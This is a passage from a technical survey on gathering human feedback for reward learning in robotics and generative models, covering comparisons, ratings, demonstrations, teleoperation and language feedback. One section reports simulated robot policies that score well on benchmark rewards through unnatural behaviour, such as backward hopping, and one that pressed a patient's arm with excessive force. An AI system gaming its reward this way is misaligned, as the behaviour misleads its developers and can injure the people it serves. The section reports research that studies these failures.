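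Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work in which regret described people's choices better than partial return. They then tried to change how people choose, so that the answers would fit whichever formula the developer uses. They first taught all participants the game's rewards, which let the researchers calculate what each formula predicted for every pair of clips.

| What the researchers did | Answers moved towards partial return | Answers moved towards regret |
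|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant number beside each clip | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to calculate it, in the same game | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in one game, then tested them in another | Yes | No |

Showing the number is impractical because it requires the true reward, which the developer is trying to learn. Training people is more realistic, but it didn't always help. Ten people in each group labelled 50 pairs. Training people to use regret led to better learned rewards than no training, but training them to use partial return did not, even though their answers had moved in the intended direction. In the new game, people trained to use regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method, and the researchers suspect they were tired from learning the method and then a second game. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in only some settings.

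Counting coins on a grid is much easier than estimating what a robot arm could still achieve. For most collections, annotators can probably use no more than a clear instruction about whether to judge the events in the clip or the agent's prospects. The developer should fit the formula that matches that instruction.

### Clips from different stages of a task

The delivery clips started from the same square, but in practice the clips in a pair usually start in different situations, because the developer cuts them from whatever the agent has been doing. One clip may show a robot reaching for a window handle and the other the robot pulling the window open.

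In *STAIR*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) tested how people judge such pairs. They took short clips from different points in an expert policy's attempts at opening a window, and asked people which clip did more to achieve the task. People clearly preferred the later clips. The expert acted well throughout, so both clips in a pair should have had almost no regret, and people judging by regret would have split about evenly. The participants apparently judged how close the robot was to finishing, which the question may have encouraged.

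Such an answer is reasonable, but it teaches the reward model little about how to reach for the handle well. If a task has five equally common stages and the developer pairs clips at random, only one pair in five shows the same stage in both clips. Luan and colleagues prove that if the stage alone decides every pair from different stages, the number of extra comparisons grows, in the worst case, with the square of the number of stages. They also cite research suggesting that people find it harder to compare different kinds of activity.

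STAIR favours pairs of clips from similar stages. It learns how easily the current policy gets from one situation to another and treats situations that are close in this sense as the same stage, so nobody has to define the stages. A collector should probably keep some pairs from different stages, because comparisons within a stage cannot show that an open window is worth more than a hand resting on the handle.

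### Clips that look the same

Two clips from the same stage may be so similar that nobody can tell which is better. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) measured how often people chose the clip with the higher true reward, using 60 pairs of 1.5-second clips for each difference in reward. The smaller the difference, the more often people chose the wrong clip. The annotators were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well, so hired annotators might make more mistakes.

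A common way of choosing pairs makes this problem worse. Developers often train several reward models and ask people about the pairs on which the models disagree most, because those answers should be the most informative. Suppose that each model's estimate of the reward gap between two clips is off by about 1 point in either direction. If the true gap is 0, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip ranges from 27% to 73% across the models. If the first clip's reward is 4 points higher, the range is only 95% to 99%. The method therefore tends to pick the pairs that people find hardest to judge. The proof by Mu and colleagues assumes that the models are equally uncertain about every clip. Real reward models may also disagree because a behaviour was missing from their training data, and people might find those pairs easy to judge.

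This method has a drawback besides annotators' mistakes. Christiano and colleagues also chose pairs by disagreement, and found that in some tasks this worked worse than choosing at random, even with synthetic labels that were always correct.

S-EPOA first trains the agent to perform a range of distinct behaviours, then looks for pairs on which the models disagree and whose expected rewards differ greatly. The researchers tested it with a simulated annotator that could not tell apart attempts with similar total rewards. The share of pairs this annotator could tell apart rose from 33% to 48% for a running cheetah-like robot, but only from 25% to 29% for a running four-legged robot.

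*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the answer that two clips are too similar to compare, which many methods discard. Its system learns a map of behaviours, placing clips close together if people could not choose between them and far apart if one was clearly better. It then favours asking about pairs at distances where clear answers have been common. With a simulated annotator that skipped many pairs, robots trained this way opened a drawer 83.5% of the time, compared with 72.7% for the best other method. For inserting a peg, the success rates were closer, at 24.3% and 22.0%.

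Both methods make the annotator's work easier by avoiding close pairs. But as with disputed pairs of images, a reward model trained only on obvious differences may be poor at ranking the similar attempts that a policy produces late in training.

### What the camera hides

Two clips can differ greatly in ways that a viewer cannot see. The standard rewards for Christiano's robot tasks included a penalty for turning the joints too forcefully. The researchers removed it because people cannot see that force in a clip and so could not have taught the penalty. They also told contractors to expect to answer "can't tell" often when a pendulum had moved off the side of the screen.

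*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows how much this depends on the task. The researchers had AI systems write reward functions as code, trained simulated robots on them and checked whether high benchmark scores meant good behaviour. Two of the researchers rated 257 clips from 22 tasks (the paper also gives 21) on a five-point scale for how fully the robot completed the task. The table compares their ratings with the benchmark scores, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

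| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm handling objects | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple robots, mostly moving about | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Robot arm caring for a person | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid robot walking or crawling | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two low correlations seem to have opposite causes. In the care tasks, such as scratching an itch or bathing someone in bed, the raters lacked information that the benchmark had. The benchmark score depends on whether the tool touches the right place with suitable force. The robot arm often reached the person and held a plausible pose, but the camera was too far away for raters to tell whether it was touching the target, so they scored it too generously. One policy for scratching an itch did well on the benchmark but at one point pressed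 on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

The humanoid robot benchmark rewarded staying upright and moving forward, and nine policies earned more than 75% of the available reward in ways that the raters judged unnatural. A scripted robot that hopped along facing backwards scored about as well. Low agreement with a measured reward therefore does not show that annotators are unreliable, and the collector has to watch some of the disputed clips to find out whether the annotators or the reward is wrong.

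These correlations are rough. For the care tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.00 to 0.76, and both raters were familiar with the tasks. The raters agreed more on completion (a rank correlation of 0.83) than on whether the robot had acted naturally (0.54), although both rated only 24 clips for completion and 17 for naturalness. Their stated confidence was a weak guide to accuracy. High-confidence ratings were closest to the benchmark, but low-confidence ratings were slightly closer than medium-confidence ones.

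A collector can make clips easier to judge by choosing a better camera angle, adding a close-up or displaying quantities the video doesn't show, such as speed or contact force. In one study, researchers re-rendered some clips after people noticed that the camera hid the outcome. Raters could also flag a clip as impossible to judge, and did so 13 times.

Displaying the reward itself is riskier. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, asked five volunteers to compare clips of a robot opening a window and showed each clip's total reward above it. They meant the number only as a soft reference, since people do not judge by total reward alone. Someone comparing the backwards hopper with an ordinary but slower walk would probably choose the walk, even if its measured reward were lower. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that displaying such a number changes people's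 choices even when they are not told to use it. The labels then partly repeat the number and may lose the human judgement they were meant to record.

### Rating clips one at a time

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Others have returned to ratings, partly because a comparison cannot record that both clips are bad. In 2024, White and colleagues introduced rating-based reinforcement learning, in which annotators put each clip into a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good".

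Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out a weakness in that method. It gives each class a band of predicted reward and pulls every clip's prediction towards the middle of its band. With three equal bands between 0 and 1, it pulls the prediction for every "good" clip towards 0.83, even if some are clearly better than others.

Their own method uses only the order of the classes. It takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted reward and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its class. If the model ranks the "good" clip first, the "bad" clip second and the "neutral" clip third, the last two are each one place off, and the loss is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or 0.67. The order of clips within a class does not affect the loss.

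Eight people tested the method by giving 100 ratings in one or both of two robot tasks. Each person chose how many classes to use, and the number ranged from 4 to 12. Some classes contained a single clip, and people often gave different ratings to clips with similar true rewards. The new method still trained better robots than the earlier one. But the researchers fitted separate reward models for each participant, so they didn't have to reconcile the participants' scales. Anyone who pooled the ratings would have to, because a score of 4 could be the top of one person's scale and in the lower half of another's.

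Participants reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 out of 7 on the NASA-TLX questionnaire. They all gave ratings, so this result cannot show that rating is easier than comparing. Kharyal and colleagues cite White's study as evidence that rating is easier. That claim fits the lunar-lander results of Koppol and colleagues.

While an agent is still learning, the same rating can come to mean something different. A robot that takes three steps before falling may look good on the first day and poor a week later. In simulations, Kharyal and colleagues adjusted the rating classes during training, distinguishing finely between poor attempts at first and later grouping them into a single "low quality" class. With human annotators, a collector could occasionally mix in early clips to see whether their ratings have shifted.

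### Showing many behaviours at once

A collector can also ask people to compare groups of clips, and Kompatscher and colleagues designed an interface in 2025 that shows many behaviours together. If an annotator prefers one group of five clips to another, that one answer labels up to 25 pairs. As with rankings, though, one mistake can make several labels wrong. If the preferred group contains the worst of the ten clips, five of the 25 labels are wrong.

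Comparing groups of clips seems to work best for differences that people can see at a glance, such as which robots have fallen over. Annotators could easily miss a brief slip or a slightly faster walk with ten clips playing at once, so they would still need to judge those from pairs or single clips. Sorting the clips by stage of the task first would also help, because annotators may otherwise prefer the group with more robots close to finishing.

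## Collecting demonstrations

To give a demonstration, an annotator has to produce good work, not just recognise it. How much harder that is depends on the medium.

The gap between judging an answer and producing one is smallest for text, because most annotators can write. They still need to know the subject, since someone who doesn't know that a slack bowline can work loose will leave that warning out of their own answer too. Developers mostly use written demonstrations for initial imitation training, not to learn a reward. When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, it stopped collecting written demonstrations at 27,540 because the model's own answers were often as good as the annotators', and it put more effort into comparisons. Its researchers argued that a model trained by imitation copies bad examples as well as good ones and cannot surpass its best writers, whereas people can often recognise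 a better answer than they could write. As models improve, hired writers can presumably teach them something new only on increasingly specialised subjects.

Few people who can judge a picture of a harbour could paint one, so a collector can instead ask annotators to choose a reference picture from existing photographs or artwork. The choice rule's option set is then the pictures they were shown, not every possible picture, so the developer doesn't have to guess it. Annotators can also edit a generated picture, which shows that they prefer the edited version to the original but not that it is the best picture possible.

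An annotator who can tie a bowline can film a demonstration of it, but some video prompts, such as a dragon landing in a harbour, describe things that can't be filmed. Existing footage can stand in for some demonstrations. It shows how real ropes and water move, but a reward model trained to prefer it to generated clips might learn to recognise camera noise instead of good motion.

People can easily do many robot tasks with their own hands but find them hard when operating a robot through a controller. A recording of a person doing the task can therefore replace a demonstration on the robot, if software can translate hand movements into robot movements.

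### From a demonstration to a reward

The choice rule, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(\beta r)$, treats a demonstration as one choice from a huge set of options. There are more than a million possible ten-move routes with four directions at each step. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues avoid listing every option by treating a demonstration as a series of choices, one for each move (*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, 2022). The value of a move is its immediate reward plus the reward the person can expect afterwards.

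An example with only three routes shows how this can go wrong. A robot has to carry a cup across a room with a rug. The person wants it to keep off the rug, so their reward subtracts 4 points for each metre on the rug and 1 for each metre travelled. The person tries to steer the robot around the rug but clips the corner by mistake. The developer is deciding between this reward and another that subtracts only 1 point for each metre on the rug.

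| | Around the rug | Clipping the corner | Straight across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of route | 8 m | 6 m | 5 m |
| Distance on the rug | 0 m | 1 m | 3 m |
| Reward if the rug costs 4 (true) | −8 | −10 | −17 |
| Reward if the rug costs 1 (wrong) | −8 | −7 | −8 |

Clipping the corner is the best route under the wrong reward. The effect of this depends on the $\beta$ that the developer assumes. The next table starts with both rewards equally likely. In the last column, the person has also compared videos of the first two routes and chosen the one that goes around the rug. The developer interprets that choice with $\beta = 1$.

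| $\beta$ assumed for the demonstration | Chance of clipping under the true reward | Chance of clipping under the wrong reward | Belief in the true reward | Belief after the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2% | 91% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 12% | 58% | 17% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 37% | 38% | 49% | 76% |

With a $\beta$ of 3, the developer treats the clumsy route as nearly perfect and becomes almost certain of the wrong reward. One comparison hardly changes that, and a robot trained on this reward would clip the corner because the reward favors it. With a $\beta$ of 0.2, the demonstration gives almost no evidence about the reward, but the comparison can then move the developer toward the right one.

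A cautiously low $\beta$ reduces what can be learned from a good demonstration. If the person had steered neatly around the rug, the belief in the true reward would have risen to 96% with a $\beta$ of 3 but only 64% with a $\beta$ of 0.2. A developer could make up for the difference by collecting more good demonstrations, whereas additional clumsy ones of the same kind would only strengthen the wrong conclusion.

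Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. They advise choosing a low value when in doubt. With a low $\beta$, the true reward doesn't always fit a perfect demonstration best, so their argument that a low value is safe with a perfect demonstrator doesn't hold in general. In the example, a reward that subtracted 10 points per metre of rug would fit the neat detour even better. Their simulations support the advice better, since underestimating $\beta$ did less damage than overestimating it.

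A better solution is to measure $\beta$ for each form of feedback by asking people to act on a reward they have been given. Ghosal and colleagues tried this with seven people, who gave demonstrations and comparisons for five known rewards in a small grid world. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by adding slippery controls. Using the measured $\beta$ instead of 1 improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. In simulations, measuring $\beta$ also helped with short-sighted demonstrators, but not with over-optimistic ones, whose systematic errors don't resemble random slips.

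### One demonstration, many comparisons

Good demonstrations seem to teach so much because each one implies a comparison with every alternative. In *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, Larian, Belsare and colleagues gave a learner in simulated grid worlds up to 15 demonstrations or 40 answers of another kind. After four demonstrations, the learner's policy was close to the best possible. With comparisons, it improved at first but levelled off short of the best. Corrections did better than comparisons. Emergency stops, which show only that the learner should have stopped, never led to a reliably good policy.

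Comparisons would still narrow down the reward more than demonstrations if the number of answers were unlimited, but few projects could collect that many. The simulated demonstrations were also optimal, unlike most demonstrations people give.

Ghosal and colleagues found that when $\beta$ is the same for demonstrations and comparisons, demonstrations are more informative than comparisons if $\beta$ is high and less informative if it is low. A careless demonstrator can take any of a huge number of routes, most of which reveal little about the reward. In a comparison, the collector can pick two routes that differ in a useful way, so even a careless answer gives some information.

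Collectors must also decide when they have enough feedback. Larian and colleagues tested a method that draws many rewards consistent with the feedback so far and calculates how far the current policy falls short of the best policy for each one. Collection stops when the shortfall is small for a large share of these rewards, such as 95%. This rule was usually better at identifying when to stop than waiting until the reward itself was known with certainty, because several different rewards can lead to the same good policy. Both this rule and the alternatives failed for emergency stops. Like the choice rule, it depends on the assumed $\beta$, so collection could end too soon if clumsy demonstrations are treated as near-perfect.

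### Skilled and unskilled demonstrators

Most recent robot studies train the policy to imitate demonstrations directly instead of learning a reward, which makes the demonstrator's skill even more important. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026), people used their hand movements to steer a simulated five-fingered robot hand and put a mug in a box. With the same display, six novices succeeded in 53% of attempts and four experts in 90%. The novices also reported a higher workload (79 versus 63 on NASA-TLX).

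Policies trained on novices' demonstrations did worse than those trained on experts', even when the researchers used only successful demonstrations. With 100 from each group, the novice-trained policies placed the mug within 400 time steps about 48% of the time, and the expert-trained policies about 62%. The experts had taken shorter paths and repeated the task more consistently.

Making the task easier for novices did not reliably make their demonstrations better. Another six novices saw the robot hand as a set of dots, with only those on the thumb and index finger highlighted. They succeeded in 73.5% of attempts and reported less workload. But when the same standard type of policy was trained on their successful demonstrations, it succeeded only 46% of the time, slightly less often than with the first group's. When Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the policy the positions of the dots instead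 of a full 3D view, its success rate was 57% with these demonstrations and 56% with the first group's. With six people per group, small differences mean little, but a collector can't judge an interface only by how many successful demonstrations it produces.

Large collections mix people of very different skill. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) notes that novices gave inconsistent demonstrations in RoboTurk, a crowdsourced robot collection, and that BridgeData V2, with more than 60,000 recordings, also contains poor ones. Even skilled operators tire and fall into the same few movements, according to *FieldGen* (2025). A good collection therefore needs variety in the situations it covers and consistency in what people do in each situation. It should also record who gave each demonstration. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) used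 50 demonstrations from each of six operators (two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced), which let the researchers study how mixed skill affects training.

### Steering a robot

A demonstration can be short. In *COBALT* (2026), 18 people steered robots with smartphones, and a successful demonstration took on average about 10 seconds for lifting an object and 78 seconds for a transport task with two arms. These averages leave out practice and failed attempts. Some published times are also best cases. In *Duet* (2026), the researchers' most experienced operator steered the robots, sometimes with an assistant to reset the scene.

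The controls have a large effect. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people gave 168 demonstrations by moving the robot's arm by hand, using a joystick, or gesturing in the air. The robot then replayed each demonstration at least three times, unless a replay looked unsafe.

| Task | By hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a peg | 17 s, 88% success | 26 s, 99% success | 38 s, 93% success |
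| Touching a point with a probe | 20 s, 83% | 39 s, 80% | 42 s, 72% |
| Wrapping a cable | 24 s, 58% | 65 s, 53% | 75 s, 49% |

Moving the arm by hand was always fastest, and everyone called it the easiest. The joystick was the most reliable for the simple peg task, where the gripper mainly had to move straight down. Most failures came from poor handling, such as a slipping grip, rather than from misunderstanding the task. A successful replay shows that a recording works in the same scene, but not that a policy can learn from it.

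In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) trained policies on one person's demonstrations. The person gave 100 demonstrations of each of three tasks by moving the robot's arm by hand, with a virtual-reality controller and with a SpaceMouse, a small joystick that controls movement in every direction. Moving the arm by hand produced the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but the worst for pressing a soap pump, because the recorded positions did not include how hard the person had pushed.

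In the same study, 12 other people needed less practice to move the arm by hand and found it less mentally demanding but more tiring. Most would have chosen a controller to collect a large number of demonstrations. *DexDirect* (2026) also reports that moving the arm by hand took less mental effort and more physical effort, with a lower overall workload. Mixing the two methods may be a good compromise. For turning over the glass, a policy trained on 100 demonstrations, some given by hand and some in virtual reality, succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, one more than a policy trained on 100 given by hand.

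The newest alternative, *Hand2Robot* (Akash, Nag and colleagues, 2026), doesn't require steering a robot. People wore an iPhone on a headband and did the task with their own hands. Software reconstructed the hand's movements, identified the type of grasp, converted the grasp to one a two-fingered gripper could make, and rendered what the robot's cameras would have seen. Three adults aged 28 to 85 each gave 20 demonstrations of putting a cube in a bowl with their own hands, 20 with a SpaceMouse and 20 with a virtual-reality controller. Policies trained on the hand demonstrations succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the SpaceMouse and 12.2% for the controller.

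Everyone used their own hands last, after practising the task with both controllers, so the true gap may be smaller. The software also expanded each set of 20 recordings to 100 by changing the camera angle and lighting. Still, the three people's results were similar when they used their hands and varied widely when they used the controllers, which suggests that much of the difference between demonstrators came from handling the device. The rendering works only for rigid objects, so the method could not yet teach a robot to tie a bowline.

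### Starting with a demonstration

A collector can use a demonstration as a starting point and leave the details to easier forms of feedback. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), 15 people taught a robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. They steered it with a keyboard, and many struggled. Each person taught it once with five demonstrations and once with a single demonstration plus 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these numbers so that a simulated user would teach the robot about equally well either way.

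Real people preferred the robot taught with the mixture. The robot taught with demonstrations alone often didn't try to reach the goal, because its reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. Participants also preferred teaching with the mixture, but did not rate it as easier, perhaps because the system took about 45 seconds to prepare each comparison. In a simulated version of the task, starting with three demonstrations was worse than starting with one. The researchers attribute this to the poor quality of the extra demonstrations, which made the learner too confident in the wrong reward, as in the rug example.

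*Interactive Robot Task Learning*, by Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues, also began with a poor demonstration. At Bielefeld University, an experimenter moved the arm of a Pepper robot to show it how to swing a ball on a string into a cup, but the movement missed. Thirty participants then helped the robot improve, all starting from that same demonstration. To compare ratings with comparisons, the study had half of them give each attempt one to five stars and the other half choose the better of two attempts.

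| | Comparisons | Star ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First successful catch, with people judging | Attempt 19 | Attempt 36 |
| Share of attempts that succeeded, with people judging | 30% | 18% |
| First successful catch, with cameras judging | Attempt 28 | Attempt 24 |
| Share of attempts that succeeded, with cameras judging | 19% | 25% |

The two groups used different learning algorithms, so Hindemith and colleagues repeated the experiment with cameras that measured how far the ball landed from the cup. The comparison algorithm then lost its advantage, which suggests it had learned faster because of the human answers. In interviews, many of the people giving stars said they had changed their standard. At first they gave five stars when the ball came near the cup, but after the first catch they gave five stars only for catches, so a near miss could earn far fewer. Someone comparing two attempts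 could keep choosing whichever came closer. The groups did not differ significantly in workload or total time, and neither thought its robot had learned better.

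## Collecting feedback in words, marked errors and corrections

A two-star rating for a robot's throw doesn't show whether the ball went too far left or too low. With language feedback, people can explain their judgement, say where the fault is and describe how to improve the result. But people write vaguely and in uneven detail. One annotator lists four faults and another writes "looks odd", and an annotator who doesn't mention a fault has not necessarily approved of it. Developers must also convert the words into a reward, which can add errors.

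Suppose an annotator writes "the hand looks wrong and it moves too fast". What a learner can recover from this depends on the medium:

| | "The hand looks wrong" | "It moves too fast" |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The place, if there is only one hand, but not whether the fingers, the pose or the lighting is at fault | Nothing, because a picture doesn't move |
| Generated video | The place, but not the moment | The direction (slower), but "it" could be the hand, the camera or the whole clip |
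| Robot clip | Perhaps a bad grip or position, or perhaps only an ugly rendering that the policy cannot change | The direction, for a quantity that software can measure, but not how much slower or at which point |

In all three cases, the comment also does not indicate how serious the faults are. An output that received this comment may still be better than one that received none, so comments alone are not enough to rank outputs.

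### Mapping a comment to a change in behaviour

"Too fast" is easiest to use for the robot, because speed is a measurable feature of its behaviour. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, built a reward from comments of this kind. They first trained two encoders, neural networks that turn their input into a list of numbers, one for robot clips and one for comments. Each training example had two clips and a sentence about how they differ, such as "move faster" if the robot is faster in clip B than in clip A. The loss was

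$$-\log \sigma\big(\psi \cdot (\phi_B - \phi_A)\big)$$

where $\phi_A$ and $\phi_B$ are the encoded clips and $\psi$ is the encoded sentence. The loss is small when the sentence points in the same direction as the change from A to B. This stage requires no preferences, since "move faster" can describe a difference that nobody wants.

When a person later watches a clip and comments on it, the method adds the encoded comment to the encoded clip. The result, $\phi + \psi$, stands for an imaginary clip with the fault corrected, and the reward model learns to prefer it:

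$$P(\text{improved} \succ \text{original}) = \sigma\big(r(\phi + \psi) - r(\phi)\big)$$

A second term in the loss uses the fact that the person could have asked for a different change. If they asked for a slower movement, the reward model also learns to prefer the slower clip to clips changed in other ways, such as one that stays farther from the stove. This makes sense if people mention the most important fault, but they may mention the one easiest to describe.

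The encoders assigned the wrong direction to 15% of test comments in one simulated setting and 17% in another. They also handle only the kinds of difference in their training data, which for the real robot were speed, distance from a pan and success in picking up a spoon. "The hand looks wrong" matches none of these. The method is designed for one feature per comment, so someone would have to split the example comment in two. Hirota and colleagues leave vague comments such as "Be careful around that stove" to future work.

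The amount of change is largely lost as well. Training pushes every encoded comment towards the same length, so "slightly slower" and "much slower" produce steps of about the same size. If the reward were a weighted sum of features, the original clip would also cancel out of the formula, and "slower" would have the same effect on the learned reward whether that clip was fast or slow. The researchers instead used a neural network, which can learn that a moderate speed is best if the comments cover clips both faster and slower than that.

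They tested comments against comparisons by having ten people teach a real robot arm to pick up a spoon that hung above a pan. Each person typed 20 comments on single clips and made 20 comparisons. Half the participants started with comments and half with comparisons. After every five answers, participants rated the clip that the learned reward ranked highest. In a survey at the end, average scores were 23.9% higher for comments than for comparisons. A comment, including the typing, also took 11.3% less time than a comparison. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), the conference version of the study, first reported both figures.

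The ratings of the robot's best clip also favoured comments, and the difference over the whole session was statistically significant. Nine of the ten people found comments time-efficient, compared with one for comparisons. However, more people found comparisons convenient (eight) than comments (six).

The setting suited comments. The researchers had trained the encoders on the three features that mattered for the task, and the robot had only 32 recorded clips to choose from. The same ten people had also just practised giving comments in another study. Comments saved less time than one would expect from watching one clip instead of two, probably because typing took up much of the difference. Comments seem a good choice when a collector can predict what people will complain about, but this study cannot show how well they work when complaints are unexpected.

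### Treating a revision as preferred

A developer can also have a model revise the output to follow the comment, then train on the assumption that the revision is better. For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, annotators marked phrases they liked or disliked in long answers from a small language model and ticked reasons from a list. The same model then rewrote the disliked phrases one at a time, from first to last. Each new version became the preferred output in a pair with the version before it, so 277 answers produced 1,303 pairs.

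When people compared the resulting models, the one trained on these pairs had an Elo score of 1634, and one trained on ordinary comparisons had 1465. That gap means winning about 73% of the time, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points, so the true advantage could be slight. A model trained only on pairs of the original answer and the final revision did almost as well, at 1612. A model trained to imitate the final revisions scored 1377, no better than the untrained model's 1383. The benefit therefore seems to come from the contrast between the two versions in each pair.

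The main risk is that nobody checks whether the revision is better. If a model corrects the claim that a bowline cannot come loose but leaves a later sentence that relies on it, the new answer contradicts itself. The researchers acknowledge that such half-revised answers may be worse than the originals. They also found that training on nearly identical pairs with DPO could make the model degenerate badly, and they got better results from a loss designed for such pairs.

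Revising a video is even riskier. A developer could respond to the comment "it moves too fast" by slowing the playback, but this would also slow the waves and the people in the background, and the policy would learn to produce slow motion.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a related method for text. A model revises its answer after reading a critique and is then trained to give the revised answer without the critique. The method weights each revision by an estimate of its reward, which guards against bad revisions but requires some other way to score them.

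### Letting a language model read the words

A language model can extract labels from a comment instead of changing the output. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLBFF* with comments that more than 7,000 annotators wrote on pairs of AI answers. A language model listed the principles behind each comment, such as "accuracy of information", and recorded whether the answer met each one. It also had to quote the words in the comment that supported each label. They then trained reward models to predict whether an answer meets a stated principle, and these did better than a Bradley–Terry model trained on similar data.

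The researchers removed principles that an answer only partly met, because "partly" could mean anything from 10% to 90%. They then kept a principle only if all the other annotators had mentioned something similar. About 100,000 of the original 1.2 million principles remained, an average of 1.27 for each comment that still had any. If every answer had three comments, about two-thirds of the comments had no principles left.

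The filter protects against odd opinions and extraction errors, but it would also remove a serious fault that only one annotator noticed, such as the false claim about the bowline. More than half of the remaining principles were single words such as "clarity". A comment that a line of code has the wrong symbol may end up as "accuracy: no", without the location or the correction. In a check of 126 examples, at least two of three people judged the label faithful to the comment in 88.9% of cases, with a kappa of 0.45.

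A collector can also reverse the order, writing the criterion first and then asking which output meets it better. Jin and colleagues did this for *Omni-Reward*, a collection of 3,725 pairs from nine tasks in several media. Each pair comes with a criterion in free text, and the preferred output can change with it. For a question about quantum superposition, a formal definition wins if the criterion asks for research-level detail, and a comparison with a spinning coin wins if it asks for something a lay reader can picture. The reward model receives the criterion $c$ as an extra input:

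$$-\log \sigma\big(r(c, x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(c, x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Good criteria were hard to write. The researchers discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the three annotators disagreed. The researchers report an alpha of 0.70, but the annotators were PhD students who co-wrote the paper, so hired annotators might agree less.

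The researchers trained their reward model on 248,000 ordinary preference pairs and 69,000 pairs with a criterion written by GPT-4o. The table shows how often the model picked the right output in the human-labelled collection, leaving out ties.

| What the AI system generated from a text prompt | Trained without criteria | Trained with criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 62.3% | 85.8% |
| Images | 68.0% | 67.1% |
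| Video | 68.9% | 72.8% |

Training with criteria helped greatly with text but not with images, perhaps because a model can interpret a criterion correctly without being able to detect whether an image meets it. None of the training criteria applied to generated video.

A scoring model may also rely on its own preferences instead of the criterion. Jin and colleagues asked two older language models for their preferences, first without the criterion and then with it. On pairs where a model's first choice conflicted with the correct answer, accuracy was 26.3% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet than on the other pairs. Some of this drop would occur even if the models followed every criterion faithfully, because the conflicting pairs include some that the models find hard to judge.

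*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) lists other ways to use a language model, such as having it score small pieces of an output or write the reward function. Some methods need no reward model. They train the policy on outputs paired with the comments they received, then ask it for an output that would earn praise.

### Marking errors in text

Marking an error records where it is, so a model does not have to find it from a description. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), crowd workers marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases and false statements in answers to factual questions. They could not mark missing information in an answer, so they marked the omitted facts in the source passages instead.

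The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The policy receives a reward at the end of each segment, which is part of a sentence for relevance, a sentence for truth and the whole answer for completeness:

$$r_t = \sum_k \sum_j \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\; w_k R_k(x, y, j)$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives segment $j$, $w_k$ is that model's weight, and $T_j^k$ is the position where the segment ends. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. If one sentence in the dinghy answer wrongly claims that a slack bowline is safe, the reward model for truth gives that sentence a low score and the others high ones. An ordinary reward model would give the whole answer one score, so the policy would get no direct signal about which sentence lowered it.

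A separate experiment tested how much it helps to know where in a text the problem occurs. The researchers trained a language model to avoid toxic text, applying the same automatic toxicity detector either once to the whole text or after each sentence. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one score for the whole text and to 0.081 with a score for each sentence. For factual questions, training on marked errors also reduced all three kinds of error more than training on comparisons did.

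The separate rewards can conflict. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, an answer about the wrecked ship *Costa Concordia* became long and gave the cost of the disaster twice. When they removed the completeness reward, the answer left out the disaster itself. The developer therefore has to weight the rewards carefully, as with a checklist of yes/no questions.

Some newer projects use AI models to mark errors. For *Text2Grad* (2025), GPT-4o wrote a critique of each summary and picked out up to two good phrases and two poor ones. This is much cheaper than paying people to do it, but the labels then reflect GPT-4o's judgments rather than human ones.

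### Marking images and correcting descriptions

Annotators can mark the flawed part of an image instead of writing something vague like "the hand looks wrong". For *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, three annotators examined each of 18,000 generated images. They marked points where something looked implausible or did not match the prompt, and clicked on the words in the prompt that were not depicted correctly. Each point covers a disc whose radius is one-twentieth of the image's height. In an image 1,024 pixels high, the disc is about 100 pixels across, so a mark on one bad finger may cover much of the hand.

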